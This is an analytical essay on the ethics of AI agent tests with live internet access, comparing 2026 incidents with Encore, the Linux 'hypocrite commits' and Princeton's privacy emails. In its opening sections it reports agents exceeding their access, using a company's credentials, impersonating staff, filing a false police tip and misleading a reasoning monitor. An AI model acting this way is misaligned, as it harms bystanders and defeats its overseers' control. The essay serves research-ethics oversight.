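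In July Anthropic found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That rate probably understates the risk in runs where Claude got internet access, because it counts every run in which Claude could have obtained access, and in most of them Claude presumably never did. Anthropic also missed a set of transcripts in that search. In August, while gathering material for METR, it came across the January incident and then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. It reports finding no other case of similar or greater severity.

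Neither figure gives the risk of an ordinary experiment with live access. Estimating that risk would require a count of the experiments in which an agent went online and nothing happened, and nobody keeps one. The App Store test by Kapoor and colleagues was nearly uneventful, but most uneventful runs probably never get published. The known cases also come from organisations that store millions of transcripts and began searching them after OpenAI's disclosure. A university group might never find out that its agent had misled a shopkeeper. The public list of cases could therefore exaggerate how dangerous a typical experiment is while leaving out many small harms.

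The most serious intrusions happened under unusual conditions, with agents instructed to attack something and their developers' usual safeguards turned off. Anthropic tested the filters on one of its released models and concluded that they would have blocked its three main incidents. This is a good reason not to generalise from those incidents to a student's agent running on a commercial model. But the October cases weaken that reassurance. Trajectory left the model's built-in protections on, according to Geekweek, and its test wasn't about hacking. (Trajectory identified the model as Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch hasn't verified.) A filter that looks for cyberattacks would also have been unlikely to stop a politely worded tip to the police.

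Impossible or broken tasks recur across all three kinds of access. Trajectory set one deliberately, AISI's prompts sometimes implied one, and Qubit reports that 30 to 40% of the exercises in the OpenAI test were faulty. Anthropic noted the same pattern in many of its October cases. Nobody can say how much a broken task raises the risk without the uneventful runs for comparison. But checking that a task is solvable takes little effort, and a reviewer could ask for this check whether or not the plan mentions the internet.

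Most of this evidence comes from the organisations that caused the incidents, and first accounts can change considerably, as Anthropic's did in September. Outside checks have been limited. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at events between 7 and 13 July, and had no mandate to examine how OpenAI had investigated the breach or planned to prevent another. Anthropic has since signed an agreement giving METR wider access for an initial eight weeks, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

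### Internet access as an exception

AISI and Anthropic have both changed their defaults. Before July, AISI routinely gave agents open internet access in this kind of test, which it describes as common practice in the field. Granting access must now be "actively justified rather than a default". AISI is also building finer controls over which parts of the network its agents can reach, and monitoring that can block actions during a test.

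In August, Anthropic set a new default for cybersecurity tests, both its own and those of partners who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. These tests should run in a sandbox without internet access, and testers should verify the configuration before every evaluation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) allows exceptions for tests that need the internet, but Anthropic will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt an agent that leaves its declared scope. Prompts must also set limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of describing the environment, because the description in Irregular's tests was false.

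The October cases led Anthropic to cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that it can control and track what its agents do, according to UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*. It dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. This makes models harder to compare, because the web-search benchmarks that developers use for comparison run on the live internet by default. Trajectory similarly now recommends strictly isolated environments, even for tests unrelated to cybersecurity.

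These organisations have in effect adopted an affordance trigger for themselves, since anyone who wants to put an agent online must first justify it. This is not yet full prior review. AISI's announcement leaves open who has to accept the justification, and under Anthropic's August rules the company and its evaluators judge their own tests. None of the changes gives a say to people like the maintainer on GitHub or the owner of the German wiki.

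Monitoring may not be enough either. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its cybersecurity incidents. But one set of monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to the same wrong conclusion, that nothing was real. A rule about justifying internet access would not have helped the organisations that Irregular's tests reached, since nobody had asked for access. The new requirement relevant to them is the check, before each evaluation, that the sandbox is sealed.

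## What did the Encore dispute show about people who never agreed to take part?

Nobody asked the owner of the German wiki or the maintainer on GitHub whether they wanted to take part in an AI test. A decade earlier, researchers who measure the internet argued about a similar problem with Encore, a system that involved no AI. Sam Burnett of Georgia Tech and Nick Feamster of Princeton built Encore to find out which websites governments block. It used the browsers of people who hadn't agreed to help and wouldn't have noticed unless they inspected a page's code.

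### How Encore worked

To learn whether a country blocks a website, somebody usually has to try opening the site from inside that country. Earlier projects mostly asked volunteers to install special software, and few did. Burnett and Feamster (2015), in *Encore*, described a way to use ordinary browsers instead:

1. The owner of a website adds one line of code to a page.
2. When someone visits the page, that line makes the visitor's browser fetch a small program from the researchers' server.
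3. The program tells the browser to load something from another site that a government may be blocking. Often this is the site's favicon, the tiny icon that browsers show beside a page's title. The program keeps the icon hidden.
4. The browser registers whether the icon loaded.
5. The program sends the result to the researchers, who estimate the visitor's country from their IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection.

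Browsers normally stop one site's code from reading another site's content. But any page can embed images from other sites and detect whether each one loaded, which was all the information Encore needed.

A single failure proves little, because the visitor may just have a bad connection. Burnett and Feamster therefore assumed that, without filtering, at least 70% of attempts would succeed, and calculated how likely a country was to have so few successes by chance. If the probability was 5% or less in one country but not in others, they concluded that the country was filtering the site. With 20 attempts, for example, 10 or fewer successes would meet the 5% threshold. The method needed many measurements from each country, so a handful of volunteers wouldn't have been enough.

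Between May 2014 and January 2015, Encore recorded 141,626 measurements from 88,260 IP addresses in 170 countries. China, India, Britain and Brazil each supplied at least 1,000, and Iran, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and others each supplied more than 100. At least 17 site owners had installed Encore's code, and probably many more, since three-quarters of the measurements came from sites that hid their addresses from the researchers.

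### From 300 addresses to three sites

Encore began collecting data in March 2014 with a list of more than 300 web addresses. The addresses came from Herdict, a project that gathers reports of blocked sites. Herdict's list included human rights and press freedom groups as well as social media.

Within days, Burnett and Feamster were discussing the project's ethics with a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute. *6.2.3 Encore*, a section of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, identifies him as Ben Zevenbergen, then a graduate student, who had contacted them with his concerns. On 2 April, Burnett and Feamster limited Encore to favicons, but only because they had too little data for each address. On 5 May, they cut the list to a few sites for ethical reasons. In the experiments they published, about 30% of visitors' browsers contacted the researchers' own test servers and the rest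 contacted Facebook, YouTube or Twitter.

After restricting the collection, the researchers still had to decide what to do with the data they already had. Two days after the May change, they submitted a paper with results from the original list to the Internet Measurement Conference. In September they submitted another paper, using the April list, to a different conference. Only the paper they sent in January 2015 to SIGCOMM, a leading conference on computer networking, used the shortest list.

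### The objection

A government that logs web traffic could record a visitor's IP address next to a request for a banned party's website, even though the visitor had no idea their browser had made the request. Zevenbergen and Smith (2015), in *Ethics in Networked Systems Research*, give the hypothetical example of a laptop in Beijing repeatedly requesting the website of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Narayanan and Zevenbergen (2015), in *No Encore for Encore?*, point out that Encore's published list of addresses never included a Falun Gong site.

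Narayanan and Zevenbergen also summarise the objections of SIGCOMM's programme committee, the researchers who choose its papers. The committee argued that requests from online advertising at least notionally reflect what a user meant to do, while Encore's did not. It worried about users in countries without due process, and believed that most people affected by censorship would be unlikely to agree to the measurements.

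Nobody knew how likely harm was. Narayanan and Zevenbergen quote Roger Dingledine, who led the Tor anonymity project, as seeing "little reprisal against passive consumers of information". But they also note that the US National Security Agency monitored visits to pornography sites and planned to use this information to discredit people it considered radicalisers. Neither they nor Burnett and Feamster report that anyone was punished because of Encore. This is only weak reassurance, because the researchers knew little more about visitors than their IP addresses and probably wouldn't have heard if any had been punished.

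### Did ordinary browsing already carry the risk?

Burnett and Feamster replied that ordinary pages already make browsers contact other sites without asking the user. Users can't control most of this traffic, so an unexpected request is weak evidence of what they wanted. Similarly, US research rules treat a study as minimal risk if the harm it is likely to cause is no greater than what people encounter in daily life.

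This was a good defence of the final version of Encore, because Facebook buttons and YouTube videos appeared on so many pages that another request would hardly have stood out. It was a much weaker defence of the original list, since few ordinary pages would make a browser in Iran contact a human rights group's website. The defence was also strongest for the sites where testing revealed least. The published results confirmed that Pakistan, Iran and China blocked YouTube, and that China and Iran blocked Twitter and Facebook, all of which researchers already knew. Burnett and Feamster conceded that the most interesting addresses to test may be the ones most likely to get users into trouble.

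They also argued that measurements like Encore's would become safer as they spread, because censors would see such requests everywhere. But the earliest visitors would have sent these requests while they were still unusual. Narayanan and Zevenbergen add that censors might respond by shutting off internet access altogether.

Their main criticism of the comparison is that it could lead to an "ethical race to the bottom". Advertisers' tracking already violates users' expectations, and academics have obligations that advertisers may not feel. If researchers may do whatever is already common online, their standards will fall whenever commercial practice gets worse.

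### Would asking have made things worse?

Burnett and Feamster considered consent impractical because they would have had to explain, in many languages, how browsers request content from other sites, and few people would have taken part. Censorship research would then have continued to depend on activists who put themselves in danger. They also thought consent could increase the risk to users, because people who had signed up could no longer honestly deny responsibility for their browsers' requests. In their view, consent never lowers a user's risk and only relieves researchers of some of the responsibility.

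Narayanan and Zevenbergen answer that deniability may not protect anyone in a country without fair trials. The claim that consent never lowers risk is also wrong about people who would say no. A dissident already under surveillance could have declined, and Encore would then have added nothing to her risk. If the committee was right that most people affected by censorship would have refused, the obstacles to consent included their objections to the study as well as translation.

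The researchers could also have done more to inform visitors without getting full consent. On Encore's own website, they told visitors that their browsers were making measurements and let them opt out of future ones. But they advised other site owners that they probably didn't have to tell their visitors. Narayanan and Zevenbergen suggest requiring a prominent notice, like the cookie banners on European sites. A notice would have helped most if it appeared before the browser made its first request, because visitors can't opt out of a request that a censor has already logged.

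### Was the data worth it?

Burnett and Feamster also argued that the public needs to know what governments censor. Narayanan and Zevenbergen largely accept this. Data on censorship helps engineers build tools to get around blocks and helps political scientists understand what censors want. But the value of the data doesn't show that researchers had to get it from unsuspecting visitors.

China's firewall could be tested without using browsers inside the country. Burnett and Feamster mention earlier studies that tested it from outside, which was possible because the firewall reacts to traffic in both directions, though they note that this doesn't work everywhere. *ProtoScan* (2025), a later censorship study, used the same property to limit the number of third parties involved, with the researchers' own machines in places that don't censor connections. A reviewer in 2014 could reasonably have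 asked why browsers in China had to take part.

For *Ethical-Response Survey Report*, Schechter and Bravo-Lillo (2014) surveyed online workers and people called for jury duty in Seattle about contested experiments, including two on censorship that the Internet Measurement Conference had refused to publish on ethical grounds. Burnett and Feamster reported that most respondents thought using Encore without restrictions would be highly unethical, but objected that the survey hadn't explained the risks of ordinary browsing or the benefits of the research. More fundamentally, people surveyed in Seattle could not consent on behalf of people in Tehran.

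### What the boards and the conference decided

Before Encore started, Burnett and Feamster spoke informally with Georgia Tech's IRB and concluded from the conversation that the project wasn't human-subjects research and didn't need formal review. After the Internet Measurement Conference responded sceptically, they asked the board for a formal review, which it declined to do in September 2014. In February 2015 Princeton's board also found that Encore was not human-subjects research. Both boards held that Encore did not collect or analyse personally identifiable information, although whether an IP address identifies someone is disputed.

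Narayanan and Zevenbergen explain that the boards' definition fitted Encore badly because it concerns what an investigator learns about a person, while the danger in Encore was what a censor might learn. They also apply a test from the security researcher Simson Garfinkel, who asks whether an experiment would still be useful if a random process generated the data instead of a human. Encore would have worked just as well, or better, with robots browsing at random from people's homes. A government could have punished the visitors even though the researchers needed only their connections.

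SIGCOMM accepted the paper and printed a statement from the programme committee above the abstract. The committee said it would have rejected the paper without review if the authors hadn't consulted their IRBs, or if the boards had found the work unethical. The paper went forward because the boards "did not flag the research as unethical". That wording is accurate, but the boards had decided only that the project was outside their remit, without weighing the risk to visitors against the value of the data.

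The committee then wrote that, in its own opinion, future guidelines should bar experiments that expose users to "an appreciable risk of substantial harm absent informed consent". It did not endorse Encore's techniques or experiments. Its statement didn't specify whether Encore had exposed users to such a risk, and the answer may well differ between the list of 300 addresses and the list of three sites. According to Bit by Bit, SIGCOMM had never before published a paper with such a statement.

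By then, the committee could no longer protect any of the visitors. Narayanan and Zevenbergen make this point about conference review in general, since a committee sees the work only after the researchers have done it. Zevenbergen got the experiment changed, although he had no authority over it. (His involvement means he isn't a neutral analyst of the case. Neither is Narayanan, who had supervised a student's thesis that used a similar method.) If Zevenbergen had raised his concerns a few weeks earlier, browsers might never have contacted the sites on the first list. Georgia Tech's board heard about Encore in time but did nothing, because the project didn't meet its trigger for review.

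### From human subjects to people at risk

Two years before Encore, a group of researchers and lawyers, whose work the US Department of Homeland Security funded, had proposed a different approach. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich and Kenneally, 2012) sets out their guidance for research on computers and networks. It keeps the Belmont Report's three principles (respect for persons, beneficence and justice) but extends them beyond a study's subjects. Researchers should also respect people who "are not targets of research yet are impacted", and should assess the likely harms and benefits for everyone with a stake in the research. Under a fourth principle, respect for law and public interest, they should check which laws apply, be open about their methods and results, and answer for what they do.

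The group's most important change was to ask reviewers to look beyond human subjects to any research with "human-harming potential", as Carpenter and Dittrich did in the same year. Dittrich and Kenneally give the example of a researcher who handles malicious software running on strangers' computers. She may never deal with the owners, but her work could still harm them. Under this standard, reviewers would consider possible harm to Encore's visitors even if the data was only about censorship.

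Menlo doesn't require consent in every case. It refers to the conditions under which US rules let a board waive consent: the risk must be minimal, the waiver must not harm the subjects' rights or welfare, the research must be impracticable without it, and researchers should inform people afterwards where appropriate. Burnett and Feamster had a reasonable argument that asking everyone was impracticable, but the level of risk was in dispute, and a board has to decide whether the conditions are met. Because both boards concluded that Encore had no human subjects, it went ahead with neither consent nor a waiver.

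The Menlo Report also partly supports Burnett and Feamster. Dittrich and Kenneally tell boards to judge risks against what people experience in normal computer use, which is close to the argument about ordinary browsing. Two reviewers could follow the report and still disagree about Encore, but they would at least have to discuss the visitors.

Menlo's practical weakness is that it offers guidance but recommends no way to enforce it. The report warned that boards without enough technical expertise might wrongly exempt risky studies from review. In 2015, SIGCOMM's committee said the field still had no widely accepted rules for experiments that measure censorship. *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (2025) calls Menlo the field's most widely cited framework, but reports that review boards often still lack the expertise to judge indirect effects on people.

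The SIGCOMM dispute also led to a workshop in August 2015 with 55 participants from computing, law, philosophy and the social sciences. Zevenbergen and Smith report that the workshop's main suggestion was that reviewers and researchers discuss a project repeatedly instead of relying on a single decision. Participants also recommended sending a few test requests before a study in a foreign country, then talking to people who know the place. Some computing conferences have since developed ethics procedures.

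### How far the comparison with agents goes

A reviewer could have read Encore's list of addresses before the experiment and crossed out the dangerous ones, because the researchers prepared each request in advance and a visitor's browser did nothing else on their behalf. Nobody could predict who would visit the pages. By contrast, a researcher running an agent knows which machine it will use, but often not whom it will contact.

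*Agent Meltdowns* (2026), a study of how agents misbehave when they run into errors, illustrates the difference. The researchers gave agents simple, harmless tasks and introduced faults, such as broken tools or network connections. The agents had access to the real internet because hosting a full copy was impractical. After peer reviewers prompted them, the researchers checked every outgoing connection in the runs where agents had misbehaved. The agents had most often visited GitHub, Bing and Archive.org, and the researchers found no unauthorised contact with third parties. That is reassuring about those runs, but the researchers could list the sites only after the agents had visited them. Restricting an agent to approved sites would make it more like Encore, but a researcher would still have to consider what the agent could do there, since an approved site may contain a form or a message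 box.

Encore also acted through bystanders' machines, so a visitor could be blamed for something their browser had done, whereas an agent normally acts on bystanders from the researcher's own machine and accounts. A charity that receives an agent's email can at least see the message and complain, as Heifer International did when it declined the AI Village's tool. Encore's visitors saw nothing. But some of the harms in the 2026 incidents were closer to Encore's. Trajectory's agents posed as real Epoch employees, who could have been blamed for the messages, and Claude used a security company's credentials after its package ran on one of the company's machines.

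Burnett and Feamster's argument about deniability hardly applies to agents. Telling a shopkeeper that an AI agent is writing to her may spoil an experiment, but it is unlikely to put her in danger. Their appeal to ordinary browsing is more relevant. Websites already receive automated visits, and most inboxes contain spam, so researchers could argue that an agent adds little to what people already put up with. That argument is good when an agent reads a public timetable, but it fails when an agent sends the police a false tip about a murder, because such tips aren't a normal part of running a police website and a detective may act on one.

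## Are people affected by an agent's actions human subjects?

Georgia Tech's and Princeton's review boards both concluded that Encore had no human subjects. A US board reviewing a proposed agent experiment would start from the same definition of a human subject, and would probably decide that most of the people whom agents troubled in 2026 weren't subjects either, including some of those with the strongest complaints.

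### The definition, step by step

HHS defines research as "a systematic investigation", including testing and evaluation, designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. An agent test that a team means to publish will normally qualify. A company that tests its own product and keeps the results to itself could argue that the test isn't research because it was only meant to improve the product.

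If the activity is research, the board asks whether it involves a living person "about whom" the researcher obtains information. Universities can read "about whom" narrowly. University of Nebraska at Kearney's *Does my research involve human subjects?* explains that the data must be about the person, not about something else such as a product or service. Naval Postgraduate School's *NPS IRB Guidance Document About Whom Survey Interview* adds that asking people's opinions on topics other than individuals doesn't make a study human-subjects research. On this reading, a researcher could interview a shop manager about stock control without the manager becoming a subject.

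The researcher must also either get the information through interaction or intervention with the person, or obtain, use, study, analyse or generate identifiable private information, with or without contact. Interaction includes communication, and intervention includes "manipulations of the subject or the subject's environment" for research purposes. Private information includes medical records and other things that people reasonably expect to stay private, and it is identifiable if the researcher can readily tell whose it is.

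### Four people an agent might affect

The table applies this definition to four people. Each row gives two studies that could involve the same behaviour by an agent.

| Person | Probably not a subject if the study asks | Probably a subject if the study asks |
|---|---|---|
| A maintainer whom an agent emails | Does the model lie to get its code accepted? | Do maintainers accept flawed code from agents? |
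| A shopkeeper who sells to it | Can the model run a business at a profit? | Do shopkeepers charge agents more than people? |
| A website owner whose server it burdens | Can the model find facts online? | How do site owners respond to automated traffic? |
| A person it names in a false report | Does the model invent answers on web forms? | What happens to people whom agents accuse? |

The maintainer could receive identical emails in both studies, but the researchers are collecting information about the model that writes to him in the first and about his decisions in the second.

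Even the right-hand column is uncertain. At the OHRP workshop on third-party risk, Daniel Nelson described students who planned to visit pharmacies in different clothes to see whether pharmacists discriminated by race and appearance. He listed this among the studies that boards wouldn't ordinarily treat as human-subjects research, although the students wanted to learn about the pharmacists' prejudices. A board could take the same view of a study in which a shopkeeper overcharges an agent.

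The website owner may never receive a message. A review board could count slowing her server as manipulating her environment, but the researchers would learn nothing about her from it. On this reading, the owner of the German wiki would not have been a subject either, even though he had to delete posts that OpenAI's agents had apparently left there, no matter how long that took him.

The person accused in the false report could suffer the most, yet she has the weakest claim to be a subject. The agent contacts the police, not her, so she would count only if the study involved her private information. An invented accusation isn't something she told anyone in confidence. The word "generates" in the definition might cover it, but a board would have to accept that a false statement about her is private information. If the agent also came across her medical record, and the researchers kept and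 studied the log, the record would probably make her a subject.

A definition that depends on what researchers want to learn also gives them a reason to pay less attention to the people their agents meet. A team may need a board's approval only if it records how strangers react.

### Whose message is it?

The Common Rule describes interaction as contact "between investigator and subject". Researchers who give an agent a mailbox may not know that it has written to anyone until they read the log, so they could argue that they never interacted with the recipient.

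HHS and OHRP describe the rule's phrase "employees or agents" in ways that don't fit software. An institution takes part in human-subjects research when its employees or agents do certain things, such as obtaining data by interacting with people. HHS describes employees and agents as individuals who act on the institution's behalf, and OHRP's *Guidance on Engagement of Institutions in Human Subjects Research* gives staff, students, contractors and volunteers as examples.

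Emails sent by a mailing program count as the researcher's own, even though the program isn't her employee. The sensible view is that a researcher who sets up an agent to write to people is likewise communicating with them through it. A review board that disagreed could still treat the message as an intervention, because it changes the recipient's surroundings for the sake of the research.

This reasoning gets weaker as the agent departs from the plan. If an agent that is only allowed to read websites finds a way to post on one, the researcher didn't plan the contact and may not have wanted it, so it is hard to say that she manipulated anyone for research purposes. The Common Rule therefore applies most clearly to planned contact, and much less clearly to the contact in many of the 2026 incidents.

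### The Linux maintainers

Two earlier cases without AI agents show how boards apply the definition when researchers contact strangers on purpose. In August 2020, the doctoral student Qiushi Wu and his professor Kangjie Lu, of the University of Minnesota, sent deliberately flawed code to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. They wanted to find out whether someone could get such flaws past the people who review contributions. They called the changes "hypocrite commits" because the code looked helpful but could introduce a security flaw. *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that they published a paper on the experiment the following February.

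Wu and Lu hadn't asked the university's board beforehand because they didn't consider the project human research, according to TechRadar's *Linux Foundation demands action from university found meddling with kernel*. Lu approached the board only later. It agreed with him, and the researchers said they had received a formal exemption letter. (An exempt study does have human subjects, but belongs to a category that the Common Rule excuses from most of its requirements. "Exempt" and "not human research" are therefore different findings, although neither leads to a full review.)

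The board's conclusion is hard to defend. The researchers wrote to particular people and drew conclusions from how they responded. The review process they studied consisted largely of the maintainers' own judgment, which weakens the argument that the data described a process, much as an interview about stock control describes a shop. In a comment on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one of four researchers who had complained about the paper in November 2020 called the project "intentional research on human subjects" and said that wasting people's time without their consent was itself a harm.

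The maintainers' anger peaked in April 2021 because of a misunderstanding. Another developer at Minnesota had posted a faulty patch that came from an experimental bug-finding tool. Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, relaying LWN's reporting, explains that kernel developers suspected the earlier experiment was still running. They were wrong, but the suspicion was reasonable because that experiment had deceived them. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who oversees the kernel's stable releases, banned all contributions from the university, and developers began to remove patches they had already accepted from it.

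Mike Dolan, a senior vice president at the Linux Foundation, which supports the kernel's development, wrote that kernel developers "are not test subjects". According to LWN, the foundation's Technical Advisory Board then reviewed every known contribution the researchers had made to the kernel. It recommended an internal review process for patches and a guide to good practice for researchers. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) apologised for the extra work the department's "inappropriately designed" project had caused.

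The university also counselled Lu on his mistakes, according to Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting*. Professor Oakes, an epidemiologist who was the university's spokesman on the matter, was frustrated with the Linux leaders' demands. Much of the remaining disagreement was about what review boards are for. Computer scientists don't generally expect their experiments to need a board's approval.

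In AISI's July 2026 test, an agent treated a GitHub maintainer similarly, with invented people added to pressure him. But he would have had a weaker claim to be a human subject than the Linux maintainers, because Wu and Lu were testing whether reviewers would notice bad code, whereas AISI was testing the model.

### The privacy emails

Later in 2021, computer scientists at Princeton and at Radboud University in the Netherlands studied how websites handle the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act, which both let people ask what data a company holds about them. The researchers emailed popular websites at addresses that were likely to receive such requests. They found many of the addresses with an automated system, and the *Princeton-Radboud Study on Privacy Law Implementation* (2021) acknowledged that some emails might reach the wrong place.

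The emails appeared to come from members of the public who might one day make a request. They were sent from domains created for the study, including one ending in .ru, and asked for a reply within 45 days. Domain Name Wire reports that many site owners read this as a veiled threat. Boing Boing's *Princeton study tricked small websites into thinking they could be sued* (2021) quotes a privacy lawyer with more than ten years' experience who said that even he would have needed to do some research to answer. He expected that many small businesses, unaware that they were part of a study, would pay outside lawyers for help during a pandemic.

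Princeton's board had again found no human subjects. The researchers were asking about websites' procedures, so the finding follows from a narrow reading of "about whom". The essay *FLOSS developers and open web activists are people too* (FLOSS stands for free, libre and open-source software) objects that volunteers run many independent online services. The objection is strongest for a site with one owner, because the site's procedure is whatever the owner decides to do when an email arrives.

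The complaints led the researchers to stop the study early, which the board had not done. By 21 December the principal investigator, Jonathan Mayer, had apologised. The team wrote to tell recipients to disregard the emails and promised to delete the replies on 31 December, according to MediaPost's *Princeton To Delete Data From Botched 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study*. The recipients had lost time, and some perhaps money, and the researchers were left without data.

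The law firm Mishcon de Reya also pointed out that websites that had received the fake enquiries might treat real ones with more suspicion, which would make it harder for ordinary people to use their privacy rights. Those people never received an email from the study, so even a board that counted every site owner as a subject could have missed them.

A less alarming email from Princeton University (2021), dated 14 December, identified the senders as researchers, described the study and asked "a few brief questions". A board that had reviewed the project could have asked why the emails didn't all begin that way.

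### Bystanders in medical research

Medical ethicists have written about this problem for two decades and often call the people affected "bystanders". Jonathan Kimmelman, an ethicist at McGill University, came to the problem through gene therapy, in which a patient can shed the virus that carries the new gene and expose others to it. He defines bystander risk as possible harm that research activities directly cause to identifiable people or groups other than the subjects. Harm from later use of the findings doesn't count. According to the OHRP workshop summary, he sees no reason in principle why the Belmont Report's three principles should apply only to the people who enrol.

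Seema Shah, a professor of medical ethics at Northwestern University, noted at the same workshop that the Common Rule mentions third-party risk only for fetuses and breastfeeding infants. She saw no good moral distinction between a bystander and a participant who hasn't consented. She was most worried about unusual risks, because people can't take precautions against something they have no reason to expect. Few people, for example, are prepared for a machine to accuse them of a crime.

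Ethicists disagree about how much risk a bystander may bear. In 2017 a working group considered whether the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) should fund a study that would deliberately infect volunteers with the Zika virus. The group wanted the risk to outsiders to be near zero. Nobody knew how long a volunteer could pass on the virus, so the group advised against the study. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that a "near zero" limit would give bystanders more protection than is given to participants enrolled under a waiver of consent, who may be exposed to no more than minimal risk. She thought minimal risk was the right limit if bystanders are like those participants.

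She also considered a standard from negligence law, under which people may expose others to reasonable risks without asking them. Whether a risk is reasonable depends on the value of the activity, whether a safer method exists and whether people can protect themselves. For agents, the two standards could lead to different conclusions. A single polite email to a stranger almost certainly poses minimal risk, but sending it could still be unreasonable if the researchers could have got the same information from volunteers.

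Some philosophers think it is easier to justify harming a bystander as a side effect than harming a person whom a study uses to get its results. Wu and Lu used the Linux maintainers in this sense, because they needed the maintainers' responses. AISI didn't need the maintainer on GitHub, so on this view he has less reason to complain. But that also means AISI can't defend the risk to him by pointing to what it learned from his involvement.

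### Finding out who is at risk

Kimmelman's definition covers identifiable people and groups. David Resnik would also limit review to third parties researchers can identify, because otherwise a board starts making policy for the public. His definition also includes organisations, so it could cover a charity like Heifer International, whose name the AI Village's agents misused.

Shah objected that researchers can't ignore risks just because they don't know who will bear them. Donn Colby, who studies possible cures for HIV, supported her with cases from trials in which participants stop their usual treatment. Two participants had infected regular partners, whom the researchers knew and had counselled. If participants had also infected casual partners, the researchers would have been less likely to find out.

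Agent experiments present the same difficulty on a larger scale, as with the security company that downloaded Claude's malicious package. A researcher who can't list individuals could name a group, such as the maintainers of projects to which the agent may contribute. But if the agent has a browser and an inbox, the group may include anyone with an email address. The philosopher Jonathan Herington warned that when nobody can identify the third parties, cancelling the study may be the only way to remove the risk to them. With agents, a researcher can also restrict whom the agent can reach until the group is small enough to describe.

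### Should the definition be wider?

Both precedents suggest a wider definition would help. If the boards had regarded the maintainers and site owners as subjects, they could have required changes before anyone received a patch or an email. Kimmelman argues that review boards are the only established bodies that seem capable of overseeing bystander risk. Resnik fears that if the boards don't oversee it, university lawyers and risk managers will, and will block valuable research to protect the institution.

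The philosopher Daniel Hausman has doubted that review boards would protect bystanders well since at least 2007, when he wrote *Third-Party Risks in Research*. He accepts that bystanders deserve protection, and that their claim to it is arguably at least as strong as that of subjects, since nobody has informed them or asked for their consent. But he argues that the boards are already overburdened, would reach different decisions at different institutions, and might confuse the principles for subjects with those for bystanders. He concedes that he can't name a better institution.

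If bystanders counted as subjects, researchers would also normally have to get their consent or persuade a board to waive it. Nelson gave the example of clinical studies that record a family's medical history, which might become impossible if researchers had to ask every relative. Getting consent would be even harder when an agent chooses its own contacts, because researchers couldn't ask people before knowing who they were. Counting bystanders as subjects might not bring much scrutiny either, since Nelson estimated that perhaps most of his examples with recognised human subjects would qualify for an exemption.

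It would be simpler to leave the definition of a human subject alone and give boards a separate, limited duty towards bystanders. Kimmelman proposes that a board ask whether a study puts bystanders at risk and whether someone else is already managing that risk. If nobody is, the board should examine the researchers' plan and have it revised. Fernandez Lynch suggests that researchers name the relevant third parties in their application and explain how those people will be protected. A board could then ask for a spending limit or a block on outgoing email without treating a supplier as a participant in the study.

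Some guidance outside the US regulations covers a wider range of risks. The 2016 guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences advise researchers to consider a study's combined risks, including those to "groups and populations". Kimmelman also lists Canada's national research ethics policy among those that address risks to third parties, although he finds that they do so piecemeal. Under the international guidelines, researchers should weigh these wider harms without treating everyone affected as a subject. But the guidelines were written for health research, and a computer scientist working with an AI agent might never consult them.

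### Which organisations the rule covers

Even a much wider definition of "human subject" would leave out many of the organisations that test agents, because the Common Rule applies only to research with a federal link, according to the Social Security Administration's *To what does this policy apply?* Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google fall outside the rule when they pay for their own tests and no federal agency regulates the work. So do contractors like Irregular and non-profits like Sage. AISI is part of the British government, so the rule wouldn't cover its tests unless a US agency supported them.

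Federal money can bring a private organisation within the rule. HHS generally treats an institution as taking part in human-subjects research if it receives a direct HHS award for that research, even if another institution's staff do all the work with the subjects. An AI company with such an award would therefore need a board's approval for that study, unless the study was exempt, but not for its other experiments.

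US universities used to be able to put all their human-subjects research under federal oversight, whoever paid for it. To receive HHS money for such research, an institution must sign an assurance that it will follow the rules, and a university could tick a box on the form to promise to apply the Common Rule to the rest of its human-subjects research. OHRP could then oversee that research too. OHRP proposed removing the box in June 2025 and updated the form in March 2026. Universities may keep the same policy for their own purposes, but OHRP says it won't oversee research they cover voluntarily. JD Supra reports that OHRP had also lost staff, including its director, through layoffs and a hiring freeze.

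If a company or donor funds a university's agent experiment, the university's own policy and any state or local law now mainly determine whether a board must review the plan. A university could require review for agents with live access without waiting for the federal government to redefine a human subject. An AI company could do the same, but would first have to set up a board or hire one.

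## May researchers let an agent deceive strangers?

If a review board decides that a study involves human subjects, it normally expects the researchers to get the subjects' consent. Researchers who want to deceive people can't get consent in the usual way, because explaining the deception would spoil it. Boards can still approve such studies under certain conditions, but those conditions suit experiments in which the researchers decide what to tell people and whom to tell.

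An agent experiment can involve deception in three ways. The researchers may script it, as Wu and Lu did when they wrote flawed code to send to the Linux maintainers. They may hide that an AI is writing and let the model choose the words. Or the agent may lie without being told to.

### The experiment on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich tested how well AI could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that persuades them. The researchers, who have kept their names private, describe the design in a draft abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

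Their system picked new posts that a model could answer without knowing about events after 2023, and assigned each at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first read up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. In the third condition, a model trained on comments that had earned deltas wrote the replies. The system produced 16 drafts for each post, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher read the winning comment before it was posted.

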